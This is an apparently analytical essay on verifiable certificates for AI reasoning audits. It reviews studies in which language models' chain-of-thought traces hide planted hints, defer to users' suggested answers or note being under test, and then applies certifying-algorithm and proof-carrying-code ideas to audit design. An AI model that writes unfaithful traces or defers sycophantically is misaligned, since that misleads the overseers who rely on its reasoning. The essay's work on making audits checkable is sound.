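# What a checkable certificate of an AI reasoning audit should contain

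## What a reasoning audit claims and who needs to check it

A reasoning audit tests whether an AI model's answer depended on the premises the model stated for it. The model is usually a language model, a program that takes in text and computes which word or piece of a word is likely to come next. The program adds its choice to the text and repeats the computation, and can produce an essay or a medical opinion this way. The prompt is the text that a person or another program supplies at the start.

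Many current models write intermediate text, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought (CoT), before they answer. Developers use reinforcement learning, which strengthens rewarded behaviour, to train models to write these traces. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on one of the company's strongest models, describes models that learn in this way to try different strategies and recognise their mistakes before they respond.

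Take a prompt with four premises and a question:

- P1: Alex is a wumpus.
- P2: Every wumpus is a tumpus.
- P3: Every tumpus is a dumpus.
- P4: Every lempus is a rompus.
- Question: Is Alex a dumpus?

The model writes step S1, "Alex is a tumpus", then step S2, "Alex is a dumpus", and answers yes. S1 follows from P1 and P2 together, and S2 follows from S1 and P3. P4 is irrelevant to the question. The puzzle imitates ProntoQA, a collection of artificial logic problems. *Interventional Grounding Audits* (Nakamura, 2026) used ProntoQA to audit the reasoning of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Because the words are invented, a model can't know any facts about wumpuses and has to work from the prompt or guess, and whoever sets the puzzle knows exactly which premises each step requires.

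Both steps are correct, but they don't show how the model arrived at "yes". It may have combined P1, P2 and P3 as it wrote. It may also have picked "yes" because "dumpus" ends a linked series of premises, then written S1 and S2 because steps like these normally come before such an answer. The second possibility is plausible, since *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work by Boppana and colleagues on "performative" traces, in which a model keeps writing long after it has settled on its answer. The trace could be identical in both cases, but the cases differ in what the model would have written under another prompt. If S1 depends on P2, the model would not have written "Alex is a tumpus" had P2 been "every wumpus is a glumpus". This property, premise dependence, is what a reasoning audit makes claims about.

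### Why a fluent trace is weak evidence

In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) review growing evidence that a model's written reasoning can differ from the computation that produced its answer. In one example, Lindsey and colleagues looked inside Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku while it added 36 and 59. They found a mixture of ordinary calculation and something like a lookup table for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When they asked the model how it got the answer, it described adding digit by digit and carrying, which is a valid method but not the one it had used.

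Most measurements use a planted hint. The researcher asks a multiple-choice question with and without a hint that points to one option. If the model switches to that option when the hint is present, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researcher checks whether the trace mentions it. In an early version, which Barez and colleagues recount, Turpin and colleagues (2023) arranged the options so that the correct one was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose that position even when it was wrong. Accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and the traces never mentioned the ordering. Chen and colleagues (2025) used six kinds of hint, some of which simply stated the answer. When a hint changed the answer, the trace mentioned it about 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and about 39% of the time for DeepSeek-R1.

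*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), the closest successor to that test, covers many more models. It gave the same six kinds of hint to 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, in 41,832 runs. The share of changed answers whose trace mentioned the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The share also varied by kind of hint and was lowest, at 35.5%, when the hint pressed the model to stay consistent with an earlier answer.

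Newer figures are less encouraging. In 2026 the safety organisation Redwood Research reran Chen's test on thirty models (*Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models were among those that most often followed a wrong hint, and their traces rarely mentioned it. However, OpenAI releases only summaries of these models' traces, which may leave out some mentions. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) reports an October check of 109 traces in which small open models gave in to a user's suggested answer on a knowledge question they could otherwise answer correctly. A keyword search flagged two traces as possibly mentioning the suggestion, but a reading showed that neither did. The search can miss paraphrases, and nine of the stored traces break off early, so the true number may be a little above zero. OpenAI also found tests in which a planted change shifted GPT-6 Astra's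 answers while the trace gave an "independent-looking rationale".

The problem also occurs without planted hints, which are artificial. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites a study by Arcuschin and colleagues in which models could answer "Yes" to both "Is X > Y?" and "Is Y > X?".

Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a short text cannot record everything that happens in a large network, so a missing hint may show only that the trace is incomplete. In some models, more than half of the traces that the hint test flagged passed other tests of faithfulness. The objection seems right as far as it goes, but hint studies look for influences that the trace leaves out, while a reasoning audit tests whether the premises that the trace relies on had any influence. A model might be swayed by the position of "dumpus", never mention it, and still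 depend on P2.

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) came closer to the audit's question and found that the written steps mattered more when the task was harder for the model. Jia and Mu took problems that the small model Gemma-2-9B had solved, replaced one step of the trace with a wrong one, deleted everything after it and made the model continue from there. On school arithmetic, the model followed the error in 3.9% of cases and reached the right answer without mentioning the altered step in 94.5%. On a set of harder reasoning tasks, it followed the error in 40.9% of cases. A gap between the two sets remained when Jia and Mu used the same kind of alteration on both.

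Dhoot's *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* supports the same conclusion. Dhoot gave 11 models hints that either stated the answer or required a calculation to decode. With the simple hints, the rate at which models gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint was 0.03 to 0.38 above the rate with no hint. With the hints that needed decoding, the increase was at most 0.05, and models that followed them worked through the decoding openly. Dhoot adds that this figure may also be low because some models couldn't decode the hint.

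So a trace is better evidence when the model could not have done the task without writing out its reasoning. A trace for the Alex puzzle, which has only two steps, is weak evidence. The range of tasks that models can do without a trace is also growing. OpenAI found that Astra can do far more without one than earlier models could, and concluded that developers need auditing techniques that go beyond reading the chain of thought.

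### Audit reports and certificates

An audit involves three parties. The developer builds or serves the model. The auditor runs the tests and issues the result. The verifier, such as a regulator or a hospital thinking of buying the system, trusts neither of them and has to decide whether to rely on the result.

The developer can control how much the auditor sees. Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, had three days with a near-final version of Astra, including two days of high-volume access with the traces visible. It had no access to the traces of the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so it compared Astra with the older GPT-5.5. Apollo warned that the low rates of misbehaviour it found were not substantial evidence about the model, because the testing period was short and Astra's reasoning often referred to being under test. In other cases the developer is its own auditor, as with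 Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, where most of the evaluations took place in-house.

Documents like these are audit reports. They state what somebody did and found. A reader who was not there has to take that on trust, but can still review how it was reported. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, for example, compares an earlier Anthropic report with others from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and assesses how transparent and verifiable the reporting is. The analysts did not set out to evaluate the models. A review like this can find gaps in a report, but it cannot establish that the numbers are right.

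An audit's numbers can be in doubt even when everyone involved is honest. Redwood Research reran Chen and colleagues' test on DeepSeek-R1 and got different results. The model followed wrong hints far less often than Chen and colleagues had reported, and its traces appeared to disclose the hints it did follow far more often. Part of the difference in disclosure may come from the judge, a separate language model that reads each trace and decides whether it mentions the hint and relies on it. The disclosure rate was close to Chen's when Claude 3 Opus was the judge, but much higher when Claude Opus 4.8 judged the same transcripts. Chen and colleagues had not published their judge's exact instructions, so Redwood had to write its own. Without an independent standard, there is no way to tell which judge is right.

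A certificate is a claim together with the artifacts that let a verifier check it. The witness is the artifact that establishes the claim if it passes the check. The checker is the program or procedure that accepts or rejects the witness. *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act* (Jülich, 2026) distinguishes a witness from an explanation, which can cite genuine and relevant sources without showing that they support the verdict.

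Nakamura's audits come with certificates in this sense. Each certificate covers one step and one premise, and contains the model's original output, its outputs after the premise was changed, and a checksum for the files (a short fingerprint that no longer matches if anyone alters them). A verifier can recompute every verdict from the stored outputs without access to the model. Keeping the evidence in this form also helped Nakamura find two faults in an earlier version while preparing the files for release. One was in the altered prompts and the other was in the way the software matched the model's steps to the correct derivation, and neither would have been visible in a table of results. After Nakamura corrected both faults and did a new set of runs, the share of correctly solved problems that had a step that did not respond to a premise it needed rose from 28% to 66%.

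### Four things a verifier may want to know

Suppose the verifier receives a certificate for the Alex puzzle. Deciding whether "Alex is a dumpus" follows from the premises doesn't require the model, because S1 and S2 are themselves a witness that anyone can check by hand.

The same two lines are only the model's explanation, so they are not a witness for the claim that the model used the premises. To check that claim, the verifier needs to see what the model wrote when the premises were different. Either claim can be false while the other is true. If P3 had been "every dumpus is a tumpus", a model that read it backwards and answered yes would have used the premise but reasoned badly from it.

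Nakamura's checksums can show that the files match the published ones, but not that the named model, GPT-4o, produced the text in them. Redwood Research had a similar problem with DeepSeek-R1, which it accessed through outside hosting companies. The researchers checked each response against the model and host they had requested, but a host could in principle serve a compressed copy that behaves differently, and the numerical precision that hosts report is hard to verify.

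Finally, a checker needs to establish whether the auditor chose the tests fairly. An auditor could run a thousand tests and publish only the fifty that came out well. Even a choice of tests that looks reasonable can change the result. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) planted signs of a user's preference, such as a political leaning, either in the user's message or in material that reached the model through a tool. They then counted how often the answer followed the preference while the trace contained no record of a decision to do so. In all 15 models they tested, this happened more often when the preference came through the tool, with a rate 0.03 to 0.21 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. An auditor who planted cues only in the user's message would therefore report a lower rate without breaking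 any rule.

Nakamura's 66% figure shows the opposite bias. Every problem behind it involves a premise like P1, which only introduces Alex, and Nakamura acknowledges that the main test cannot detect dependence on such premises. The figure therefore reflects the test's design at least as much as GPT-4o's reasoning, and a verifier who saw only the percentage could not have known this.

Nakamura and Jülich use the word "certificate" for different things. Nakamura's certificate contains model outputs and a verdict on one step and one premise. Jülich's is for public claims, such as that a cabinet secretary was corrupt, and it records the evidence, how the claim breaks down into parts and the standard applied. Jülich's system must return "Undetermined" unless the available certificates support exactly one side. Because the formats are separate, a checker written for one would not work on the other.

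## Certifying algorithms, result checkers and proof-carrying code

Audit certificates for language models are new, but computer scientists have studied how to check a program's answer without trusting the program since the 1980s. Three of their methods are relevant to what an audit certificate should contain. A certifying algorithm supplies a witness with every answer. A result checker tests one answer, often by running the same program on further inputs. In proof-carrying code, the supplier of a program attaches a proof that the program is safe to run.

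### Certifying algorithms

In 1991 the makers of LEDA, a library of ready-made programs, added one that tests whether a graph is planar. A graph consists of points (vertices) and lines (edges) that join some of them, and it is planar if it can be drawn with no edges crossing. Two years later a researcher sent Mehlhorn and Näher, who worked on LEDA, a graph that the program had classified as non-planar and a drawing of it with no crossings. The algorithm was correct, but the code had a bug that took them some days to find. According to *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010), the two decided that a program should justify each answer in a way that its user can easily check.

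The idea is easiest to see on a simpler problem. A graph is bipartite if someone can colour its vertices red and blue so that every edge joins a red vertex to a blue one. An ordinary program for this problem answers yes or no, and the user can't tell whether a bug has affected the answer. A certifying algorithm adds one of two witnesses:

- With a yes, it gives the colouring. The user goes through the edges and confirms that each has one red end and one blue end.
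- With a no, it gives an odd cycle, which is a closed path with an odd number of edges. Take five vertices in a ring, a to e. If a is red, then b must be blue, c red, d blue and e red, but now the edge from e back to a joins two red vertices.

The algorithm finds these witnesses with little extra work. It colours one vertex red, that vertex's neighbours blue, their uncoloured neighbours red, and so on, recording which neighbour gave each vertex its colour. Then it checks every edge. If an edge joins two vertices of the same colour, the algorithm follows the records back from both ends until the two paths meet. The paths and the edge together form an odd cycle. The user needs to know only that a graph with an odd cycle has no two-colouring. They don't need to follow the algorithm or know the converse theorem, that every graph without a two-colouring contains an odd cycle.

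McConnell and colleagues put the general idea in terms of an input x, an output y and a witness w. The specification, ψ(x, y), states what makes y a correct output for x. The witness predicate, W(x, y, w), is a test that comes out true or false, and it has to meet three conditions:

- Witness property: whenever W(x, y, w) is true, ψ(x, y) is true as well.
- Checkability: it is easy to work out whether W(x, y, w) is true.
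- Simplicity: the witness property has a short proof that the user can follow.

For the bipartite test, W is true if y is "yes" and w is a colouring that gives the two ends of every edge different colours, or if y is "no" and w is an odd cycle whose edges all occur in x. The last two conditions are deliberately informal. McConnell and colleagues suggest several ways to define "easy" precisely, such as requiring the checker's running time to grow no faster than in proportion to the size of its input, but they accept that whether an algorithm counts as certifying is partly a matter of taste.

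When the checker accepts, the user knows the answer for this input is right, though the program may still have bugs that other inputs would expose. When the checker rejects, the answer or the witness is wrong, so a correct answer can be rejected because its witness is faulty.

### Two degenerate witnesses

The three conditions rule out two shortcuts. In the first, w is a full record of the program's computation on x, and W is true if the record is accurate and ends in y. Anyone can check such a record step by step, but it lacks simplicity. An accurate record of a faulty program can end in a wrong answer, so the user would have to prove the whole program correct to show that the record establishes ψ(x, y).

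A reasoning trace has the same weakness. Suppose an auditor offers S1, "Alex is a tumpus", as evidence that the model used P2. A checker can confirm that the trace contains S1 and that the answer after it is yes. But to conclude that the model used P2, one would also have to know that this model writes S1 only when P2 has influenced it, which is what the audit was supposed to find out.

The trace is also less complete than the record in the survey, because it contains the text the model wrote but none of the arithmetic that produced it. A complete record would cover every calculation inside the model. Methods of verifiable inference aim to show, without such a large record, that a given model gave a given answer to a given prompt. But even a perfect record would cover only a run with one version of P2, and the claim is about what would have happened with another.

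McConnell and colleagues show that the record of a run becomes a proper witness when combined with the text of the program and a formal proof that the program always meets its specification. Together these establish that the output is correct, and producing them slows the program by at most a constant factor. McConnell and colleagues concede that this is impractical, since people turn to certifying algorithms when a formal correctness proof is out of reach. A language model's developer could publish the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and a record of the run, but not the proof, because nobody has a formal specification of good reasoning for the model to meet.

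The other shortcut is to let W be the specification itself. Simplicity is then trivial, but checking W means solving the original problem. An auditor does something similar by defining premise dependence, stating that an answer meets the definition, and inviting the verifier to rerun the model. This may be honest, and it may take little compute for a short puzzle, but it leaves the verifier to do the audit.

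### When the input breaks the rules

Many algorithms work only if the input meets some condition, called the precondition. Binary search, for instance, looks for a number in a list by repeatedly halving the search range, which works only if the list is in increasing order. McConnell and colleagues distinguish three grades of certifying algorithm by what happens when the precondition fails.

A strongly certifying algorithm shows either that the input broke the precondition or that the output is correct, and the user learns which. One example is an algorithm that colours any planar graph with five colours so that no edge joins two vertices of the same colour. Given a non-planar graph, it returns either a valid colouring or a proof that the graph is non-planar.

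An ordinary certifying algorithm proves that either the input is invalid or the output is correct, but not which. Suppose binary search looks for 7 in the list 2, 5, 9, 14 and reports that it is absent. The witness is the neighbouring pair 5 and 9, which proves that 7 is absent if the list is sorted. But the pair doesn't show whether the list is sorted, and if it isn't, 7 could be elsewhere in it. To rule that out, the checker would have to read the whole list, which binary search is meant to avoid.

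A weakly certifying algorithm may run forever when the precondition fails. One example is a program that tries random true-or-false values in a logical formula until the formula comes out true. The values it finds are the witness, but it never stops if no values work. Some tasks have only weakly certifying algorithms, such as running an arbitrary program on the promise that it will eventually finish.

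Audits also have preconditions. A probe that changes P2 is informative only if the new wording reached the model as intended and the other premises stayed the same. One of the two faults Nakamura found before release was in the altered prompts, so these conditions can fail in practice. From the model's outputs alone, a verifier could conclude only that either the premise mattered or the probe was faulty. If the certificate also contains both prompts, the verifier can compare them to determine which.

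### The cost of a witness and the size of a checker

For some problems, certification adds almost no running time. The best known algorithms for testing whether a graph is bipartite already produce a witness, and checking it takes a negligible share of the time. McConnell and colleagues report that certification slows planarity testing by a factor of between 2 and 10. To test whether a graph stays connected after any two vertices are removed, the best certifying algorithm they knew of in 2010 took time proportional to the square of the number of vertices, while ordinary algorithms took time proportional to the size of the graph. A slow certifying algorithm is still useful because a programmer can run it on small inputs to test a faster ordinary one.

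Checkers are usually much shorter than the programs they check. In LEDA, the planarity program has 900 lines of code and its checkers have 130, while the maximum matching program has 280 lines and its checker has 26. Because the user has to trust only the checker, the supplier can keep the program secret, which matters to any developer who won't publish a model's weights.

A short checker can still be wrong. Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues (2011), in *An Introduction to Certifying Algorithms*, explain maximum matching with a dating service that wants to arrange as many dates as possible, with no client on more than one. Suppose the only possible pairs are Ann and Ben, Ben and Cara, and Cara and Dan. The best plan is two dates, Ann with Ben and Cara with Dan. The witness is a mark on Ben and Cara. Every possible date involves one of them and each can go on only one date, so nobody can arrange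 more than two. The checker for a case like this has three tests:

1. No client is on two dates.
2. Every possible pair includes a marked client.
3. There are as many dates as marks.

Alkassar and colleagues found that one published version of the checker for this problem omitted the first test. That version would have accepted a plan in which Ben goes out with both Ann and Cara while Dan stays at home, because that plan also has two dates and two marks.

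Their remedy was to verify the checker formally, which was feasible because it was so short. The verification took three proofs. The first showed that the code accepts exactly when the three conditions hold (in their general form, which also covers graphs where simple marks aren't enough). The second showed that the conditions guarantee that the matching is the largest possible. The third linked the first two by showing that the lists and arrays in the code correspond to the graphs in the theorem.

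A checker also needs the original input. McConnell and colleagues give the example of a sorting program, which could drop or replace entries and still produce an ordered list, so checking the order alone isn't enough. They recommend that the checker keep a private copy of the original input or monitor any changes to it. Similarly, a verifier of the Alex audit should start from its own copy of the puzzle, not the auditor's.

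### When the program uses chance

Everything so far assumes that a program always gives the same output for the same input. Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so two runs on one prompt can differ. The closest equivalent in the older literature is a Monte Carlo algorithm, which runs within a fixed time and gives the right answer with some probability, such as 3/4.

McConnell and colleagues argue that Monte Carlo algorithms are hard to certify with a deterministic checker. Suppose a Monte Carlo algorithm produced witnesses that such a checker could test in about the same time as the algorithm takes to run. The user could then repeat the algorithm until the checker accepted a witness. Since each run succeeds with probability at least 3/4, this would take at most 4/3 runs on average. The result would be a Las Vegas algorithm, whose answer is always right and only whose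 running time varies. So wherever the best known method is a Monte Carlo algorithm, adding deterministically checkable certificates without increasing the running time would mean discovering a better algorithm.

The solution is to let the checker use randomness too. McConnell and colleagues then require that it judge the witness correctly with probability at least 3/4, and that the user can easily understand why it does. They also extend their general construction to randomized programs. The checker runs the program several times and accepts an answer that more than half of the runs agree on. This again requires a formal proof about the program, and for each input a single output must appear with probability at least 7/8.

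A model's yes-or-no answer to the Alex puzzle could well be that consistent. Its trace probably isn't, since there are many ways to word the same step. Without a dominant answer, a checker gets no help from the fact that a program is nearly always right. In the survey's example, a program receives ten other programs and outputs ten random bits, one for each. The output counts as correct if at least one bit correctly states whether its program would ever stop. Random guessing succeeds 1,023 times out of 1,024, yet there seems to be no way to check any particular output.

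### Result checkers

A certifying algorithm must be written to produce witnesses, and nobody has written a language model that way. *Designing Programs that Check Their Work* (Blum and Kannan, 1995) deals mainly with programs that output only an answer. Its checker is a separate program that can run the untrusted program on other inputs.

Kompella and Adleman (1991), in *Fast Checkers for Cryptography*, give Blum's original definition. Let f be the function that a program P is supposed to compute, x the input, and k a number that the user picks to set the level of confidence. The checker must meet two conditions for every program P that always stops:

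- If P is right on all inputs, the checker outputs "correct" with probability at least 1 − 1/2ᵏ.
- If P(x) ≠ f(x), the checker outputs "buggy" with probability at least 1 − 1/2ᵏ.

A checker could satisfy this trivially by computing f(x) with another program known to work and comparing the results. Kompella and Adleman exclude this shortcut by requiring the checker to run much faster than any program for f, not counting the time P takes to process the checker's queries.

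They built a checker for modular exponentiation, which is central to RSA encryption and means finding the remainder when aᵇ is divided by m. Suppose P returns 4 as the remainder when 3⁴ is divided by 7. The checker picks another exponent at random, say 2, and runs P on 3² and 3⁶. Because 3⁴ × 3² = 3⁶, the product of the first two answers must leave the same remainder as the third. If P returns 2 and 1, the answers are consistent, since 4 × 2 = 8, which leaves 1. If P had wrongly returned 5 for 3⁴, the product would have been 10, which leaves 3, and the mismatch would have exposed the error.

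This works only if P is right about most other exponents, so the checker has to test that first. Direct calculation would be too slow, so the checker starts with small exponents and works up to larger ones, using P's answers and checking them as it goes. The number of multiplications it needs grows with log log b, whereas the fastest algorithm Kompella and Adleman knew of for the calculation itself needed a number that grows with log b. For an exponent of 1,024 binary digits, those quantities are about 10 and 1,024, before constant factors.

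Some checkers need neither a witness nor further questions. In 1977 Freivalds published a check for matrix multiplication, which McConnell and colleagues present for n × n grids of 0s and 1s, with arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0. Given matrices A, B and C, the user wants to know whether AB = C. The obvious way is to multiply A by B, which takes about n³ steps by the schoolbook method. Faster methods exist, but none needs as few as n². Freivalds' check does:

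1. Choose a vector v, a column of n random 0s and 1s.
2. Compute Bv, then A(Bv), and separately Cv.
3. Accept if A(Bv) = Cv, and reject otherwise.

If AB = C, the check always accepts. If AB ≠ C, it rejects with probability at least 1/2. In that case, some row of D = AB − C contains a 1 in some position j. With the other entries of v fixed, changing entry j of v from 0 to 1 flips the product of that row and v, so exactly one of the two equally likely values makes the product non-zero and reveals the error.

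For example, let A have rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), and let B have rows (1, 0) and (1, 1). The true product has rows (0, 1) and (1, 1), but suppose a program returns rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), with the last entry wrong. Of the four possible vectors, only (0, 1) and (1, 1) expose the error, so one run of the check catches it half the time. With k independent vectors, the chance of missing an error is at most 1/2ᵏ, which is less than one in a million for 20 vectors. The bound requires that the program have no access to v before it returns its answer. Otherwise, it could return a wrong matrix that passes the check.

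### Why result checkers do not fit reasoning

A result checker's guarantee rests on f. The rule that 3⁴ × 3² = 3⁶ holds for correct answers no matter which program produced them, so the checker can test one answer against another. A probe in a reasoning audit also runs the untrusted program on a second input, but a model's reasoning has no such f. The Alex puzzle has one right answer but several good derivations. The model might combine P2 and P3 into "every wumpus is a dumpus" before it mentions Alex, and no specification makes that trace correct and the original one wrong.

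Even for the final answer, where an f exists, the definition puts no requirement on the checker when P is right about x but wrong about some other input, as Mori and Itoh (1994) point out in *On Checkers, Self-Testers, and Self-Debuggers*. The checker may output either verdict in this case, which is the one that matters most for a reasoning audit. For example, a model that answers yes to every puzzle of this kind is right about Alex but wrong if we change P2 to "every wumpus is a glumpus". A reasoning audit exists to detect such a model, but a valid result checker may pass it.

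Mori and Itoh also assume that the program is static, meaning that its output depends only on the current input and not on earlier questions. A model that picks words at random breaks this assumption, and so does a hosting company that switches to a compressed copy halfway through the audit. If certain widely held assumptions about computational difficulty are true, some functions have no checker, even for static programs.

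An audit can borrow the practice of testing the program on related inputs chosen unpredictably. The verdict then has to be about the model's own behaviour, namely that it wrote different things for different prompts, because there is no correct trace to compare its output with.

### Proof-carrying code

The third method is for checking whether a program from an untrusted source is safe to run. Necula observes in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) that a cryptographic signature can show who produced the program, but that trusted people also make mistakes and occasionally act in bad faith. Under Necula's scheme, the supplier sends a proof of safety along with the code.

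One of Necula's examples is a short function in machine code that adds up a list, where each entry is either a whole number or a pair of whole numbers. It goes through these steps:

1. The receiver publishes a safety policy. This sets out which operations are allowed and under what conditions, what will be true when the function starts, and what must be true when it ends. Here the function starts with a properly formed list, may read only valid memory locations, and must end with a whole number.
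2. The supplier writes the function and adds an invariant, a statement that is true every time the program begins another pass through its loop. In this case the rest of the list is still properly formed and the running total is a whole number.
3. A mechanical procedure goes through the code and computes the verification condition, a logical formula. If the formula is provable, the code obeys the policy. In the example it has two parts. One is that the invariant holds when the loop begins. The other is that each pass preserves the invariant and that the final condition holds when the loop ends.
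4. The supplier proves this formula and sends the code, the invariant and the proof.
5. The receiver computes the verification condition again from the code that actually arrived, and a small checker tests whether the proof establishes it. If so, the function can run as often as the receiver likes with no further safety checks.

The supplier does the hard part, finding the invariant and the proof. The receiver has to trust only its own policy, the procedure that computes the formula, and the proof checker, whose core can be as short as a couple of pages of code. The arrangement can also make programs faster. In another experiment, filters that select network packets ran ten times as fast as equivalent filters in a widely used system that checks each memory access as it happens. But the examples are all small, and Necula doubted that the approach would scale to realistic programs unless compilers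 produced the proofs automatically.

Tampering fails because the receiver computes the verification condition itself. If someone alters the function in transit so that it reads past the end of the list, the verification condition changes and the old proof doesn't prove it. If someone alters the proof instead, the checker rejects it unless the result is another valid proof. An attacker could change both so that the check succeeds, but then the new code also obeys the policy.

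Code that passes the check is guaranteed only to obey the policy. The policy in the example requires the result to be a whole number, but not the sum of the list, so a substitute function that always returned zero would pass. The check rules out only tampering that violates the policy, so the receiver's protection depends on how well they wrote the policy.

For an audit, the useful idea is that the receiver works out what the supplier has to prove. In the Alex puzzle, S1 needs P1 and P2, and S2 needs S1 and P3, so the verifier can list four dependences to test before it looks at any evidence. If an auditor then left out the one that failed, the certificate would be visibly incomplete. The verifier can make this list because the puzzle has exact rules. No comparable procedure can list every premise that each sentence of a model's medical opinion needs, so the verifier would have to rely on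 judgement there.

Protection against tampering carries over less well to records of a model's output. A proof that passes the check is valid no matter who wrote it or why, but a record can pass after someone has altered it. If an auditor edits a stored answer to the changed prompt from "Alex is a tumpus" to "Alex is a glumpus", the checker will accept the file and report, perhaps falsely, that the step depended on P2. A certificate that relies on recorded answers therefore also needs evidence that they came from the named model.

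### Five requirements for an audit certificate

An audit certificate can still meet much of the standard that these methods set. For the Alex puzzle, that comes to five requirements:

1. The claim must be precise. "The model used its premises" is too vague to check. "When P2 read 'every wumpus is a glumpus' and the rest of the prompt stayed the same, the model did not write 'Alex is a tumpus'" is a claim about particular texts, and a simple program can test it. If the auditor wants to claim more, for instance that the model would behave this way on similar puzzles, that needs its own evidence.

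2. The witness must be more than a transcript. It has to contain something that would have come out differently if the claim were false. The original trace fails this test, because a model that ignored P2 could have written the same words. The prompt with P2 changed, together with the output it produced, passes.

3. The checker must be small enough for the verifier to read in full or write from scratch. A program that searches stored outputs for a fixed sentence qualifies. A language model that judges whether a trace relied on a hint does not, because the result can depend on the choice of judge, as it did for Redwood Research.

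4. The verifier must derive the obligations. From its own copy of the puzzle, the checker should compute which dependences need a test and reject any certificate that omits one. In Nakamura's audit, such a checker would have marked dependence on premises like P1 as untested instead of letting it count as a failure. Where no exact rules exist, as with a medical opinion, the verifier can at least fix the list before the auditor runs anything.

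5. There must be an error bound wherever chance enters. Suppose a model that ignores P2 still leaves out S1 in one run out of ten, simply because it words its answer differently. A single probe in which S1 disappears is then weak evidence, since it would happen by luck 10% of the time. If S1 disappears in three independent probes, luck explains it only once in a thousand. Freivalds could prove the figure of 1/2 from the rules of arithmetic. The one in ten here has to come from measuring the model, so the certificate must include the runs behind that estimate as well.

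## Stating exactly what “depended on the premises” means

Suppose an auditor reports that a model's "yes" to the Alex puzzle depended on P2, "Every wumpus is a tumpus". The auditor could mean that the conclusion doesn't follow without P2, or that the model would have answered differently had P2 been different. The report could also mean that the written step S1, "Alex is a tumpus", carried P2's content to the answer, or that only P2 and the other premises in the trace influenced the model. Some of these can be true while others are false, so a certificate has to specify which one it claims.

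### Four claims

Logical need is a relation between sentences. Let Γ be the set of premises and c the conclusion, "Alex is a dumpus". The conclusion needs P2 if:

- Γ ⊨ c (the premises together entail the conclusion), and
- Γ \ {P2} ⊭ c (without P2, they don't).

P1 and P3 pass the same test, and P4 fails it. The model doesn't appear in the formula, so the conclusion needs P2 even if the model didn't use it.

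Premise dependence concerns the model's behaviour. Let f(x) be its answer to the prompt x, and let x[P2 → p] be the same prompt with the sentence p in place of P2. The answer depends on P2 if:

- f(x[P2 → p]) ≠ f(x) for at least one permitted sentence p.

The claim is true if the model answers yes to the original prompt and no when P2 is changed to "every wumpus is a glumpus". For a claim about S1, f(x) is the content of S1 instead of the answer.

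Any change in S1 counts here, even a mistaken one. If the altered prompt led the model to write "Alex is a lempus", S1 would still pass. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many faults in language models show up only when one compares responses to related prompts. Two of their formulas can make the claim more precise. Invariance, f(g(x)) = f(x), means that a change g to the prompt leaves the output unchanged, as a change to P4 should. Equivariance, f(g(x)) = g′(f(x)), means that g produces a particular change g′ in the output. For example, putting "glumpus" into P2 should turn S1 into "Alex is a glumpus".

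Mediation is a claim about the route. Let x′ be the altered prompt, and let s and s′ be the versions of S1 that the model wrote for x and x′. Let A(x, s) be the answer the model reaches from prompt x when the auditor fixes S1 as s and lets the model write the rest. S1 carried P2's content to the answer if:

- s ≠ s′, and
- A(x, s′) ≠ A(x, s).

So the new premise changes the step, and the new step changes the answer even though the prompt is unchanged. If S1 reads "Alex is a glumpus" and the model still answers yes, it may have taken the answer straight from the prompt, or it may have corrected the step because it conflicts with P2. The auditor should therefore also try the reverse combination, A(x′, s). These edits work on the text. To follow P2's content through the network, an auditor needs activation patching, which replaces some of a model's internal values with those from another run.

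Exclusivity is the claim that the stated premises were the only ones that mattered. Let S be P1, P2 and P3, and let (x_S; z) be a prompt that keeps these three and takes everything else from z, including P4, the order of the sentences and any hint from the user. The claim is:

- f(x_S; z) = f(x) for every permitted z.

A model that works through the steps but says yes only when the user seems to want it satisfies mediation and fails exclusivity.

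Barez and colleagues divide faithfulness along similar lines. They require that each step be relevant to the answer, that the answer depend on the written reasoning, and that the reasoning be sound and complete, meaning that it discloses every critical cause. Known failures violate these requirements in different combinations. A model calculating a triangle's perimeter may write that the longest side is 16, then use the correct value, 13, in the sum without noting the correction. This violates relevance, completeness and soundness, but a careful reader can spot it. The lookup table that Claude 3.5 Haiku used to add 36 and 59 violates only completeness, and Barez and colleagues hold that only access to the model's internals can reveal such a shortcut.

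Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, define mediation for a whole trace in terms of probability. They call the prompt P, the trace C and the answer A, and set three conditions:

- Sufficiency: H(A | C) is low, so someone who has read the trace has little uncertainty about the answer.
- Completeness: I(P; A | C) ≈ 0, so the prompt adds almost nothing about the answer once the trace is known.
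- Necessity: changing C changes A.

These conditions are logically independent. The Alex trace meets sufficiency no matter how the model reached its answer, because S2 contains the answer. A precise definition doesn't guarantee a good measurement. Among traces where a hint had changed the answer, 89.4% of Qwen3-8B's and 54.3% of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B's acknowledged the hint's influence, yet one measure of necessity ranked the two models in the wrong order. A certificate that claims mediation therefore also has to name the measure used.

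### Necessity, sufficiency and chains of steps

Premise dependence means that some change to P2 changes the answer, so it is a claim about necessity. Exclusivity is a claim about sufficiency, because P1, P2 and P3 together guarantee the answer. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) studies both for machine-learning models in general. In that paper, a set of inputs is a contrastive reason if some change to it alters the output, and a sufficient reason if holding it fixed preserves the output however the other inputs change.

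The definitions imply that part of the input is a contrastive reason exactly when the rest is not a sufficient reason. So a pair of prompts showing that a user's hint mattered also refutes any certificate claiming that the answer depended only on the premises.

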